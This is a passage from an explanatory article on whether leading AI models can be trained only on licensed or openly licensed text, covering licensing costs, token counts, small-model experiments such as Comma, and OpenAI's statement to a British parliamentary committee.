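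Developers could buy some of the missing data. At HarperCollins's price, $500 million would buy about 13 billion tokens of books, which would be valuable but equal to only 3 per cent of the Common Pile's size. On the same rough assumptions as before, Reddit's archive might add 680 billion tokens for far less money. An opt-in rule based on copyright licences would therefore push developers towards large platforms, whose users have usually had no say in the sale.

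Small experiments can't show how much capability the largest models would lose. The models that Fan and colleagues compared were trained on only 100 billion tokens each, so neither came close to running out of text. A leading developer trains on hundreds of times as much and would run out of permitted text very early in training. It could reuse that text, but each repetition helps less. Large models also remember more rare facts than small ones, so they would lose more knowledge if a source were removed.

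Other differences could make the loss smaller. A large developer can afford licences that a university can't. It can also train a model on mathematics and coding problems whose answers software can check, which requires less human writing. Xu and colleagues report that letting their smaller model reason before answering raised its mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

OpenAI told a British parliamentary committee in January 2024 that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material. Comma, which was trained on openly licensed work, doesn't disprove this, because it is a small model and most openly licensed work is still under copyright. But developers can use copyrighted material with permission, so OpenAI's statement is not an argument against licences. Nobody has published a leading general-purpose model trained only on permitted data, and the companies with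 enough money to try have had little reason to while courts let them train without permission.
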